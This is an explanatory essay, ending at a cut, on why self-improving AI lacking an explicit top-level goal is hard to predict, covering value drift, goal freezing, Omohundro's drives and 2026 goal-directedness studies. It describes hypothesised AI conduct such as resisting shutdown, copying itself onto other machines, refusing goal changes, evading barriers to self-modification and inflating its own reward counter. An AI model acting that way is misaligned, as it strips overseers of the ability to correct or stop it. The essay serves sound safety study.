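# Why a self-improving AI without an explicit top-level goal is hard to predict

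## What a supergoal is and what it means to lack one

A self-improving AI is one that can change its own program to become more capable. The changed program then makes the next change, possibly many times over and with nobody checking each step. The outcome depends on what determines, at each step, which version of the program counts as better. In some designs, this is a goal that the system can read and consult. In others, it is a mix of drives, or wiring that nobody designed as a goal. Since the early 2000s, writers on AI safety have worried that a self-improving AI without a readable top-level goal is especially hard to predict. They disagree about why, and about whether writing the goal down would help.

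### Goals and the goals they serve

Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's design study *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which uses "Friendly AI" to mean systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky starts with a thermostat that cools a room at 74 degrees and heats it at 72, steering it towards 73. This is goal-oriented behaviour, even though the thermostat has no representation of a comfortable room. A mind with goal-oriented cognition compares its representation of the world as it is with one of the world as desired, and picks the action whose projected result comes closest to the desired one.

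A supergoal, in this scheme, is a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is one that it pursues only because it expects the subgoal to lead to something else it values. Yudkowsky's example is a commuter who opens the car door in order to get in, gets in to drive to work, drives to do the job, and does the job to make money. Put a supergoal above the money and a second branch beside it, and the result is a small tree:

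```
Provide for the family  (supergoal)
├── Make money
│   └── Do the job
│       └── Drive to work
│           └── Get into the car
│               └── Open the car door
└── Be home in the evenings
```

If the commuter loses the car keys, "take the train" replaces the subgoal at the bottom of the first branch, but the supergoal stays the same. Subgoals change when the facts change, and they matter in a decision only as means to the supergoal.

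In Yudkowsky's example, taking action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it 8.94, a margin of 14.81. An event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's consequences later loses value and A's desirability falls to 19, the margin shrinks to 10.06 and the desirability of E to 8.35, although nothing about E itself has changed. With unlimited computing power, a system could skip the subgoals and score every action by its expected effect on the supergoal.

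Economists and decision theorists have a formal tool for scoring of this sort. A utility function is a rule U that gives every possible outcome o a number. An agent with a utility function prefers the action a with the highest expected number:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The probabilities P are the agent's beliefs, and they matter as much as the utilities. Yudkowsky describes a mind that desires a wet sponge. Suppose it assigns a utility of 1 to a wet sponge and 0 to a dry one. If it believes water has a 99 per cent chance of wetting the sponge and fire a 1 per cent chance, it uses water. If those two beliefs were swapped, it would set the sponge on fire, even though its utility function was the same.

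A utility function can also be purely an observer's description. Economists attribute one to shoppers because it fits what they buy, even though the shoppers have never stored one. A system with an explicit goal holds that goal in a form it can read and use to judge its options.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system self-modifies when it changes its own code, its decision procedure or its weights, the numbers that training sets in a neural network. The change need not improve the system. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite themselves to escape detection while keeping the same underlying algorithm. Ordinary self-improvement does make a system better, but the gains tend to shrink until they stop. A program that speeds up other programs might gain 20 per cent when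 someone applies it to itself, 3 per cent on the next pass, and soon nothing. In recursive self-improvement, each gain makes the system better at finding the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine surpassing people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion".

People have long disagreed about whether a machine can keep improving itself. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that half a century of attempts had stalled and that sceptics spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy", but he thought unlimited self-improvement was possible. AI companies now have their models write much of their code, though people still do part of the work.

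A seed AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. If a programmer replaces its fast sorting routine with a slow one, the AI will sooner or later notice and restore the fast one, because it would choose that routine anyway. It may also remove any feature that it cannot justify under its current goal system. The AI therefore uses its goal system to judge every proposed change, including changes to the goal system itself. If it has a supergoal, it judges each rewrite by whether its successor, the rewritten version, will bring about more of what the supergoal describes. Without a supergoal, the standard it uses can vary from one rewrite to the next.

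### Three ways to lack a supergoal

A system may have several competing drives and nothing to arbitrate between them, as people do. Yudkowsky finds no single level of the human mind at which supergoals sit. They could be a person's declared philosophy, the emotions, or pain and pleasure. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues contrast a machine that maximises one explicit goal with a mammal that pursues a mix of aims, implicit in the relative strengths of different rewards. An AI built like the mammal, with drives for both curiosity and caution, might discover that it could learn faster by rewriting itself to be less cautious. Curiosity would favour the change and caution would oppose it. With no higher goal to rank the two, the decision would depend on which was stronger at that moment.

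Richard Loosemore proposes leaving out a supergoal on purpose. As Herd and colleagues summarise his proposal, he would give an AI a very large number of motivating concepts, so that their combined influence protects it against sudden shifts in motivation.

In other systems the goal exists only as a pattern in what the circuitry does. A thermostat is a harmless example. Yudkowsky also imagines an adding machine that moves from number to number, adding 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, so an observer concludes that its goal is 67. Then it comes to 61 and adds 8, which makes 69. The machine never stored the number 67. It had acquired a separate reflex for each number, and did not yet have a suitable one for 61. An implied goal is a summary of past behaviour, so it may not predict what the machine will do in a new case. Such a machine also could not check a proposed rewrite of itself against its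 goal, because it contains no representation of that goal.

A system can also have a stated goal that does not govern its self-modifications. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented rules of thumb for making discoveries and scored each rule's worth, up to a maximum of 999. One new rule earned nearly the maximum score. Lenat and his colleagues found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguards added later, so Lenat finally sealed off a small core that the rest of the program could not alter. Until then, the scores defined what counted as good but did not govern changes to the scoring itself. Yudkowsky, who reprints the story, expects a seal like Lenat's to work early in an AI's development but fail in the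 long run.

### Neural networks and written constitutions

Trained neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, mostly have implied goals. Training adjusts billions of weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure. That measure is part of the training software, while the finished network contains only the weights, none of which is labelled as a goal. Researchers have to infer the goal from the network's behaviour or internal activity.

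Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to these agents. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate small grid mazes to a target square. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. The model may have a faint goal of collecting keys, or only a habit learned from text in which keys tend to matter, and its moves look the same either way. Failures are ambiguous too, because a model that misses the target may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it.

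Evidence from inside a model is firmer on a narrower question, whether it represents explicit subgoals. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a programming model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, lists of two to four small tasks and looked for an internal state that represented the next task before the model began writing its code. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Three tokens (roughly, word fragments) before the code began, a readout of this state matched the coming operation in at least 90 per cent of cases. When they copied the state into a program in another language, the model usually wrote the same operation in that language. This state is a good candidate for an explicit subgoal.

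The network does not hold this state for long. In a model of this type, carrying a state forward to a later token uses up a layer. The state became readable only after layer 40 of 64, so it could be carried forward at most 24 times, yet the model routinely stayed on a task for well over 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task list in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and works out again what remains. When they made a wider set of 250 heads read a different task list, the model switched to that list's task about 94 per cent of the time. Their evidence for the comparison step is weaker. Transplanting the signal for progress had the predicted effect in about 57 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for randomly chosen heads. They say that whether the model has a goal depends on the theory of goals. It lacks the single state,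 persisting until the job is done, that some theories require, but it satisfies theories that require only that a system represent the goal's content whenever that content causes behaviour.

For a self-improving system, it matters more where the subgoal came from. This subgoal came from text in the prompt. To find a supergoal, one would have to look for what makes the model act on such text at all, which the experiments did not do.

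A written instruction is therefore not automatically a supergoal. The model follows it because training produced a model that follows instructions, and a different prompt would give it a different task. Much the same is true of the documents in which companies set out a model's values. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for its Claude models, which it calls "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior" (*Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, 2026). Training still has to instil those intentions in the model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) demonstrates its own method for doing this. The researchers had a Claude model break the constitution down into 329 criteria, each with its own scoring scale, and then weighted the criteria to form a reward signal for training. A network trained on that signal will tend towards whatever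 scores highly, which may or may not match the meaning of the text.

The style of the document also matters. Anthropic's 2023 constitution consisted of short, precise rules. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the current one favours broad values such as wisdom and virtue and relies on good judgement. That may well produce better behaviour, but the judgement is encoded in the network's weights, so choosing between options depends partly on the network that the text is supposed to guide. A constitution would be a supergoal only for a system that valued it for its own sake and used it to judge its options, including proposed changes to itself.

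### Actions, outcomes and future goals

A system can be unpredictable in its actions, the outcomes it brings about, or its future goals. A club chess player facing IBM's Deep Blue could not have predicted its moves but would still have expected it to win. If the program could rewrite itself, the player could not infer from the moves or results of its current games whether it would still be trying to win after a thousand rewrites or would have adopted another goal, such as keeping as many queens as possible. Lacking a supergoal most directly makes a system's future goals harder to predict, which in turn makes outcomes harder to predict. Actions can be hard to predict even when a system has a supergoal. In the burning sponge example, someone who knew the goal but not the beliefs would have guessed wrong.

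Value drift is unplanned change in what a system pursues, accumulated over many modifications. Goal stability means that a system's top-level goals stay the same as it modifies itself. Herd and colleagues describe two sources of drift. In motivation drift, the preferences themselves change, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the goal stays the same but the system's understanding of the world changes. For example, someone whose goal is to protect pets has to protect cows too after deciding that cows count as pets. Similarly, a machine with the goal of maximising diamonds might keep that goal word for word and still misapply it after learning that carbon atoms have smaller parts. Making a goal explicit therefore does not guarantee that it is stable. The common remedy for motivation drift is to hard-wire the goal, but Herd and colleagues argue that this makes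 representation drift worse, because the machine cannot then use its growing intelligence to interpret what the goal was for.

There are four positions on what to expect from a self-improving system that lacks an explicit supergoal. The first is that its values will drift from version to version until one version starts to protect whatever goals it has, and those goals then stop changing. The second is that self-improvement pushes a system towards an explicit and consistent goal, so it will lack one only temporarily. The third is that a system's goals should change as it learns, and the task is to control how fast they change. The fourth is that a system more capable than its observers will act in ways they cannot predict, even if they know its goal exactly.

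## Position one: values drift and then freeze

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why* without arguing for them, because he thought the two could discuss reasons only once the positions were clear.

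His default case starts with researchers who build an AI on "shallow insights". Once the AI can improve itself, it does so haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable on the whole, but some may also shift its values. Eventually it becomes smart enough to guarantee the effects of its changes, and it then protects whatever values it has ended up with from further change. In his account, this value freeze lasts "forever".

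*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already described projects of this kind. In some, the builders try designs until they find a few that work, not necessarily knowing why, and tack them together. In others, they use a method such as directed evolution, which generates variants of a program and keeps the best performers, with no constant target guiding the selection. Yudkowsky counted both among the easier ways to wipe out humanity. His list also included a project that preserves its AI's goal perfectly but has misunderstood what the goal means, so preventing drift helps only if the goal was good to begin with.

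The newest statement of the position gives chance a larger role. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention several people they know who trace their personal philosophy to a single thought they had one day at around age six. These people doubt that the same thought would have come two days later, or mattered as much if it had. Yudkowsky and Soares expect small variations in a self-modifying AI's early thoughts to similarly decide which of its preferences win out. The anecdote is weak evidence, since nobody can rerun a childhood without the thought, but it illustrates the kind of sensitivity they mean.

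They also describe a milder outcome than the 2008 post did. An AI that modifies itself for long enough will probably reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which its core preferences change only in minor ways or not at all. Much of the change before then is deliberate. The AI notices that its preferences conflict and resolves the conflict using other preferences it already has.

### How errors change the judge

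Suppose that version $S_t$ of a system judges possible rewrites by a standard $C_t$, which is part of its own code. It accepts a rewrite if the new version scores higher:

$$C_t(S_{t+1}) > C_t(S_t)$$

The new version judges the next rewrite by $C_{t+1}$, whatever standard it now contains. If the previous rewrite changed that standard, even slightly, the change affects every later decision. The system never compares its standard with $C_0$, the one its builders gave it.

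Small changes in values can add up even when every version is careful. Suppose each version accepts only a successor that agrees with it on at least 99 per cent of value judgements, and each rewrite changes a random 1 per cent of them. Every rewrite would pass the check, but after 100 rewrites only about 37 per cent of the original judgements ($0.99^{100}$) would never have been changed.

Some changes will be mistakes. For example, a rewrite that compresses the system's memory might blur a distinction that one of its drives depended on. Others will seem to the system to be improvements. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI with an impulse towards curiosity. As it gets smarter, it works out that curiosity is a crude stand-in for calculating the value of information. It can now do that calculation directly, so it may remove the impulse unless it has come to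 value curiosity for its own sake. People mostly do, but nothing guarantees that an AI will. If it removes the impulse, its successors will choose further rewrites without curiosity influencing the choice.

A smarter system may not repair such losses, even though a seed AI would restore its fast sorting routine. Slow sorting is a defect by nearly any standard, and so are false beliefs. An AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has a reason to improve its predictions whatever it wants, but having an odd goal gives it no such reason to change the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it examines this goal, it finds that having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is a good result by its present standard. Their companion page, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, compares the process to drug addiction,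 in which each step can leave a person less willing to turn back.

The same kind of judgement freezes the system's values once the system can apply it accurately. Yudkowsky's 2001 design study describes an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. A programmer proposes to delete G3. The AI refuses because its future self would then pursue all three goals instead of two, which is better by its present standard. It would reject one of its own rewrites for the same reason, if it could tell that the rewrite would delete G3. Earlier, more haphazard versions may have had just as much reason to protect their goals, but they could not tell which rewrites threatened those goals.

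A freeze in values may not be permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) distinguishes preserving information from executing intentions and preventing disruption. An AI that can guarantee that its rewrites keep its goals has largely achieved the first, but it may still face a rival AI or people who switch it off. However, software that can copy itself exactly can avoid ageing and death, which the paper lists among the past sources of instability.

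Drift also requires an AI that is willing to rewrite itself before it can do so safely. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that self-improvement is substantially less likely than people assume. The risk of drift could itself make an AI reluctant. If an AI knows that rewriting itself may change its values, and it cares about keeping them, it should wait until it can check whether a rewrite would preserve them. Drift is therefore most likely in a system that is skilled enough to rewrite itself but either does not foresee the effect on its values or does not mind it. A patchwork of methods that happened to work could easily be such a system, since a system can be good at programming without understanding its own goals.

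### An urn with two drives

A Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory, illustrates how early accidents can have lasting effects, though it leaves out most of what a real AI would do. The urn starts with one red ball, which stands for a drive towards curiosity, and one blue ball, which stands for a drive towards caution. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. A red draw stands for a rewrite in which curiosity won and became a little stronger. If the first draw is red, curiosity has a two-thirds chance of winning the next.

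After many draws, the share of red balls settles down and hardly moves. Where it settles is a matter of chance, and at the start every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An urn that ends up almost entirely red is no stranger a result than one that ends up evenly mixed. When the urn holds $a$ red and $b$ blue balls, the variance of red's final share is

$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

The square root of this is the standard deviation, which measures how far the final share typically lies from its expected value. It is 0.29 when the urn holds only the first two balls. If the next 98 draws split evenly, so that the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the standard deviation falls to 0.05.

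| Stage | Red and blue balls | Standard deviation of red's final share | Chance that red ends up in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 1 | 0.29 | 50% |
| After a first red draw | 2 and 1 | 0.24 | 75% |
| After 98 evenly split draws from the start | 50 and 50 | 0.05 | 50% |
| After one more red draw | 51 and 50 | 0.05 | 54% |

The first draw moves red's chance of a lasting majority by 25 percentage points, and the ninety-ninth by only four. After watching the first hundred draws, an observer can predict the final mixture quite well, but adding a ball or two will no longer change it much. An observer who knows only the rules can predict only that the mixture will settle on some value.

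Yudkowsky's AI settles because it protects its current values, but the urn settles only because each new ball makes up a smaller fraction of the total. If an AI's rewrites become more sweeping as its abilities grow, its early history might matter much less than it does in the urn. The urn also can't produce a ball of a new color, whereas an AI might acquire a drive that none of its earlier versions had.

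### A billion changes without an error

Yudkowsky hoped that researchers with deep insight would build an AI that never makes a change that might alter its values. He wanted techniques strong enough to allow "a billion sequential self-modifications without losing the guarantee". The guarantee would cover the standard the AI uses to search for actions, not the consequences of those actions in the outside world. Every successor would look for the same kind of result, but it might misjudge how to bring it about.

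A billion is a demanding number. If each change has an independent chance $p$ of damaging the AI's values, the chance of getting through $N$ changes undamaged is $(1-p)^N$. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes:

$$(1-p)^{10^9} = 0.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{0.01}{10^9} = 10^{-11}$$

The error rate has to be about 1 in 100 billion. At 1 in a billion, the chance of making a billion changes without damage falls to 37 per cent. At 1 in a million, which would be excellent for most software engineering, the AI would make about a thousand damaging changes on average. Human review would not help much because the changes would come too fast. Yudkowsky thought his argument would hold even if the process took two years, which would still mean about 16 changes every second.

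Testing cannot easily establish such a low error rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100 billion, testers would need about 300 billion trials without a single error, and the trials would have to resemble the changes the AI later makes. In a 2013 post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky concluded that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause catastrophic failure. He wanted to avoid a new, independent risk at every step, rather than achieve perfect safety, and he thought this might be feasible because the inside of a computer chip is highly deterministic. A technique resembling mathematical proof could meet the requirement, if it works for a system that reasons about itself.

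The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, however. Most rewrites of a large program might never touch its values. If only a thousand of the billion did, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 for those would keep the total risk to about 1 per cent. The risk might also fall as the AI improves. If it starts at 1 in 100 and drops tenfold with each change, the total never exceeds about 1.1 per cent. Errors also need not be independent. If the AI uses the same checking program every time, and the program is sound, a billion uses are no riskier than one.

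The calculation also doesn't show how far the values of a less careful system would drift. A thousand small errors in random directions partly cancel out, typically leaving a system about 32 times (the square root of a thousand) as far from its starting point as a single error would, while a thousand errors in the same direction take it a thousand times as far. Some drift is therefore very likely in a haphazard system, but a large change in its values requires big errors or errors that tend to point the same way. Self-reinforcing preferences, like those in the addiction comparison, can make errors point the same way.

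### A system that never freezes

In *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it questioned the last stage of the argument. He quoted Yudkowsky's account of the freeze and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems will make their goals explicit, and said he no longer understood why either was true. If a program "just happens" to make intelligent decisions that people can interpret as serving certain goals, he argued, it has no particular reason to stabilise those goals. People talk about discovering their true goals because they have a word for goals, and cousin_it suspected that Yudkowsky and Omohundro were projecting this habit onto machines. A semi-haphazard AI might acquire a lot of computing power and remain semi-haphazard.

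Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, replied that all known examples of general intelligence are goal-directed. He expected simulated evolution to produce either a narrow intelligence, good at only some tasks, or a general one with goals. cousin_it answered that a lobotomised person can have a normal IQ and very little goal-directedness. After the two continued in private, cousin_it reported in the thread their conclusion that a narrow AI with no urge to stabilise its values could still destroy humanity, for instance through great skill in nanotechnology. A self-improving AI built on shallow insight therefore need not freeze its values, but it would be no less dangerous. cousin_it considered this correction probably minor.

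Another reply in the same thread partly defends the claim that values eventually freeze. On this reading, Yudkowsky had in mind an AI whose designers tried, imperfectly, to make it preserve its values. If the wish to preserve values survives the early rewrites, the AI will eventually become competent enough to act on that wish. However, drift could remove this wish as easily as any other.

There is also a statistical case for expecting a freeze. Later drift can reverse most kinds of drift, but a system that begins to protect its goals effectively stops drifting. If each rewrite has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such a system, the chance that the system is still drifting after 100,000 rewrites is about 1 in 22,000. This argument fails if the chance per rewrite is zero or shrinks quickly towards zero. An AI built like the adding machine would have to acquire a representation of its goals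 before it could protect them. Omohundro and his critics disagree about whether self-improvement tends to produce that representation.

If the AI never freezes its goals, the argument for drift still holds, and its future goals are even harder to predict, because there is no point after which anyone able to read them could rely on them. cousin_it imagined an agent that is very good at saving people on Mondays and very good at killing them on Tuesdays. Another commenter replied that this could count as a single goal, to maximise the number saved on Mondays plus the number killed on Tuesdays. Even if it does, nobody who had watched the agent only on a Monday would have come up with that goal.

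The objection does weaken the claim that the damage is permanent. A system that does not protect its current goals may let programmers correct them, though it will not protect the corrected goals from later drift either. Continued drift might also make the system less effective. A plan that takes a thousand rewrites to complete works only if the thousandth version still pursues the result, and a commenter in the same thread pictured an AI with massive drift "flailing around" with superhuman efficiency. Drift would limit long-term schemes more than sudden harm, which requires stable goals only while it is being carried out.

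### Supergoals that stay open to correction

Yudkowsky preferred stability to drift, but his 2001 design was more flexible than an early freeze. The AI that refused to give up G3 did so because it was certain of its supergoals. Yudkowsky instead proposed an AI that treats the content of its supergoal as a set of hypotheses about Friendliness, something outside itself that its programmers know more about than it does. He called this "external reference semantics".

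He gave a worked example of how a single remark from a programmer can overturn an AI's fairly confident belief about what it should want. The AI is 90 per cent confident that some action X is Friendly, so X is Friendly in 90,000 out of 100,000 possible worlds. The programmer mistakenly calls it unFriendly in only 9 of those worlds. X is unFriendly in the other 10,000 worlds, and the programmer says so in 9,000 of them. If the AI hears the programmer object, the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10 per cent to 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9 per cent.

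An AI whose top-level goal is to do whatever is in fact Friendly has a reason to keep listening to its programmers. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of finding the right description of Friendliness if it asks them, and a 50 per cent chance if it does not. A rewrite that made it ignore them would lower its chance of achieving its goal, so it should reject the rewrite. It can still accept large changes to its list of values while its top-level goal stays the same.

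Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to supergoals is not enough, because unless the designers are very careful, the AI will end up pursuing whatever signal adjusts the probabilities. In one of his imagined dialogues, an AI concludes that its real supergoal is to maximise its programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and proposes to rewire his brain to achieve this. Drift also remains a problem under this design. The list of values can change safely, but the AI has to keep treating the programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness. If an early rewrite damages that practice, later corrections will have no effect, so the practice, rather than the list of values, must survive a billion changes without an error.

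On his website, Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes this design. But he kept the distinction between a stable goal and a fixed list. In the 2008 post, he rejected giving an AI a list of things its programmers think are good. His plan was for the AI to work out what people would want after long reflection, find where those wishes agree most, and use that to write new code to replace its own.

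## Position two: self-improvement produces an explicit goal

Steve Omohundro thinks self-improvement will make AI systems easier to predict. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he asked whether people could still rely on a system's behaviour after many generations of self-improvement. He answered that self-improvement pushes systems towards a single architecture, the rational agent of economics textbooks, which maximises expected utility.

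Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, thought that self-improving neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers would all face the same pressure and end up in the same small class of designs. He acknowledged that this sounded backwards, since someone who understands today's version of a system may not understand the next one, which might seem free to change in any direction.

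If he is right, a self-improving AI may begin with competing drives, or with a goal that exists only as a pattern in its circuitry, but it will end up with a goal that it can read and pass on to its successors.

### From wasted resources to a written goal

Omohundro starts from the fact that everything a system does uses space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do useful work). He calls it a vulnerability when a system uses these resources with no benefit by its own standards. Earlier economists started with axioms that a rational agent must accept. Omohundro saw no reason why an AI with a complicated history should obey a list of axioms, so he tried to show that breaking them wastes resources.

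His simplest case is a driver who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. The driver keeps circling between the three cities, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. Someone else can also profit from circular preferences. Suppose an agent starts with C, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 for each swap to something it prefers.

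| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | B | £1 |
| Second | B | A | £2 |
| Third | A | C | £3 |

The agent now has C again and is £3 poorer, although it wanted to make every trade. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which no three numbers can satisfy.

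Inconsistent beliefs are costly too. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance that it will stay dry. The agent will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets takes £1.20 and pays out £1, whatever the weather.

The next step is for the system to notice its vulnerabilities. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, evolution would have favoured those that ignored them, but evolution corrects only mistakes that occur. Competitors, similarly, can exploit only the flaws they have found. A self-improving AI, however, could examine its own design for weaknesses that would show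 up in situations it has never met. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expected such a system to remove all its irrationalities, provided the repairs did not take too many resources.

Finally, the system writes its goals down. Its builders may have left them implicit in an algorithm, but if it can foresee the effects of its actions, it will realise that its successors will modify themselves too. Those changes will serve its present goals only if its successors know those goals. *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* quotes Omohundro's claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that if a system's objectives are only implicit in its program, "future modifications are unlikely to preserve them". Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. A system that can foresee such a change will guard its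 goals against it, which leads to the value freeze of position one.

Omohundro doubted that programmers could prevent this by forbidding self-improvement. If rewriting its code would serve its goals, a capable system would look for a way around any barrier. Even a built-in revulsion at changing its own code might not help, because the system could build a second program to do the work, or add a layer of software on top of its code and make the changes there.

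### Drives that most goals share

The argument also implies some of what these systems will do. Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its designers are very careful, even a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours in, because the robot will win more games if it stays on and has more computing power.

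The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. In a 2007 talk, Omohundro listed four such drives: towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition, and creativity in finding new ways to raise expected utility. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes drives as subgoals that many different systems develop and will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. For example, a designer could give the robot a goal that limits its use of resources, but Omohundro expected the robot would still have an incentive to acquire more if it could.

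The efficiency drive leads to a quantitative prediction. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, considered a system that divides a fixed amount of space S between two programs. Each program runs faster with more space, but with diminishing returns. If the system wants to minimise the total running time, it should adjust the division until an extra unit of space would save the same amount of time in either program:

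$$t_1'(s_1) = t_2'(s_2), \qquad s_1 + s_2 = S$$

Suppose two programs share 30 units of space. The first takes 100/s₁ seconds and the second takes 400/s₂ seconds, where s₁ and s₂ are the units each receives. An equal split gives a total of 33.3 seconds. Giving 10 units to the first program and 20 to the second reduces the total to 30 seconds, the lowest possible. Omohundro applied the same principle to processors, the choice of which memories to keep, and the relative sizes of the heart and lungs.

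An engineer who trusts this argument can predict that a self-improving system will seek such a balance, but needs to know the system's goal to predict the amounts. For example, if a second saved in the first program mattered four times as much as a second saved in the other, the best division would give each program 15 units.

Omohundro named three exceptions to the prediction that systems will protect their utility functions. First, a utility function could reward the system for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, so the system should overwrite the stored function. Second, a system might delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage if it expected never to need them. Third, in a case he credited to Carl Shulman, a system adds a desire for retaliation to its utility function and shows the change to its rivals to deter them from attacking.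 The first two cases are unlikely, but the third could matter wherever several powerful systems compete, because each might have reason to change what it values in response to what the others might do.

### Which goal the system ends up with

The money pump gives a system a reason to repair its preferences, but almost no guidance on how. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences.

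| Preference the agent reverses | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B becomes B over A | B, C, A |
| B over C becomes C over B | C, A, B |
| C over A becomes A over C | A, B, C |

Each repair stops the money pump but ranks a different option first. If A, B and C are three ways to treat the people who built the system, the choice of repair matters far more to those people than the money the system was losing.

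An observer who knew more about the system could make a better prediction. Suppose the system would pay up to £5 to get A instead of B, £3 to get B instead of C, and £1 to get C instead of A. If it reverses its weakest preference, it will rank A first. But it might instead reverse the preference it acquired most recently, or the one that is easiest to edit, and either change would also stop a trader from pumping it for money.

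The number of possible results grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options can be ranked without ties in 3,628,800 ways, all free of cycles. A ranking also doesn't determine how the agent will choose under risk. Two agents might both rank A above B and B above C, with utilities of 1 for A and 0 for C. If one gives B a utility of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the first will choose B over a coin toss between A and C, while the second will choose the coin toss.

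Writing down an implicit goal involves a similar choice. Yudkowsky's adding machine reached 67 from several numbers before it turned 61 into 69. If it recorded its goal as "reach 67", its successor would add 6 to 61 instead of 8. If it recorded its separate reflexes instead, its successor would still turn 61 into 69. Both descriptions fit the earlier behaviour from which an observer inferred the goal.

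*Early stage goal-directednesss* describes how this might happen in an AI that people trained to solve hard problems. At first the AI has a jumble of learned habits, and it seeks more resources only because they would help with its assigned task. Later, with more time to examine itself, it notices that some of its goals conflict and that it is "dutch-booking itself", accepting combinations of choices that leave it worse off whatever happens. The post compares the AI to a person who wants ice cream but also wants to lose weight, feel respectable and have fun. The person will resolve the conflict somehow, in a way that depends partly on what happened earlier.

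A commenter on the post objected that the result need not be so random. The commenter argued that it is common sense to fall back on more robust habits when habits conflict, and that the usual training methods would reward an AI for doing so. The post's author agreed that people could make informed guesses about which drives would develop, and called this an important research question, but still expected the goals of a vastly more powerful AI to be surprising. If the commenter is right, developers may be able to influence the result considerably before the AI resolves the conflicts between its habits, but much less afterwards.

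In his 2007 talk, Omohundro called the choice of utility function the critical issue and compared it to making a wish to a genie who grants exactly what people ask for. He did not claim that self-improvement would select a good goal. If a chess robot's utility function rewards a large number in the register that counts its wins, for example, the robot can increase the number without playing. It can't satisfy the function that way if the function refers to games won in the world. Designers can try to avoid such errors by supplying an explicit goal at the start. If they leave the system to work out its own goal, they may not learn what it is until the system has begun to protect it.

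### What the theorems prove

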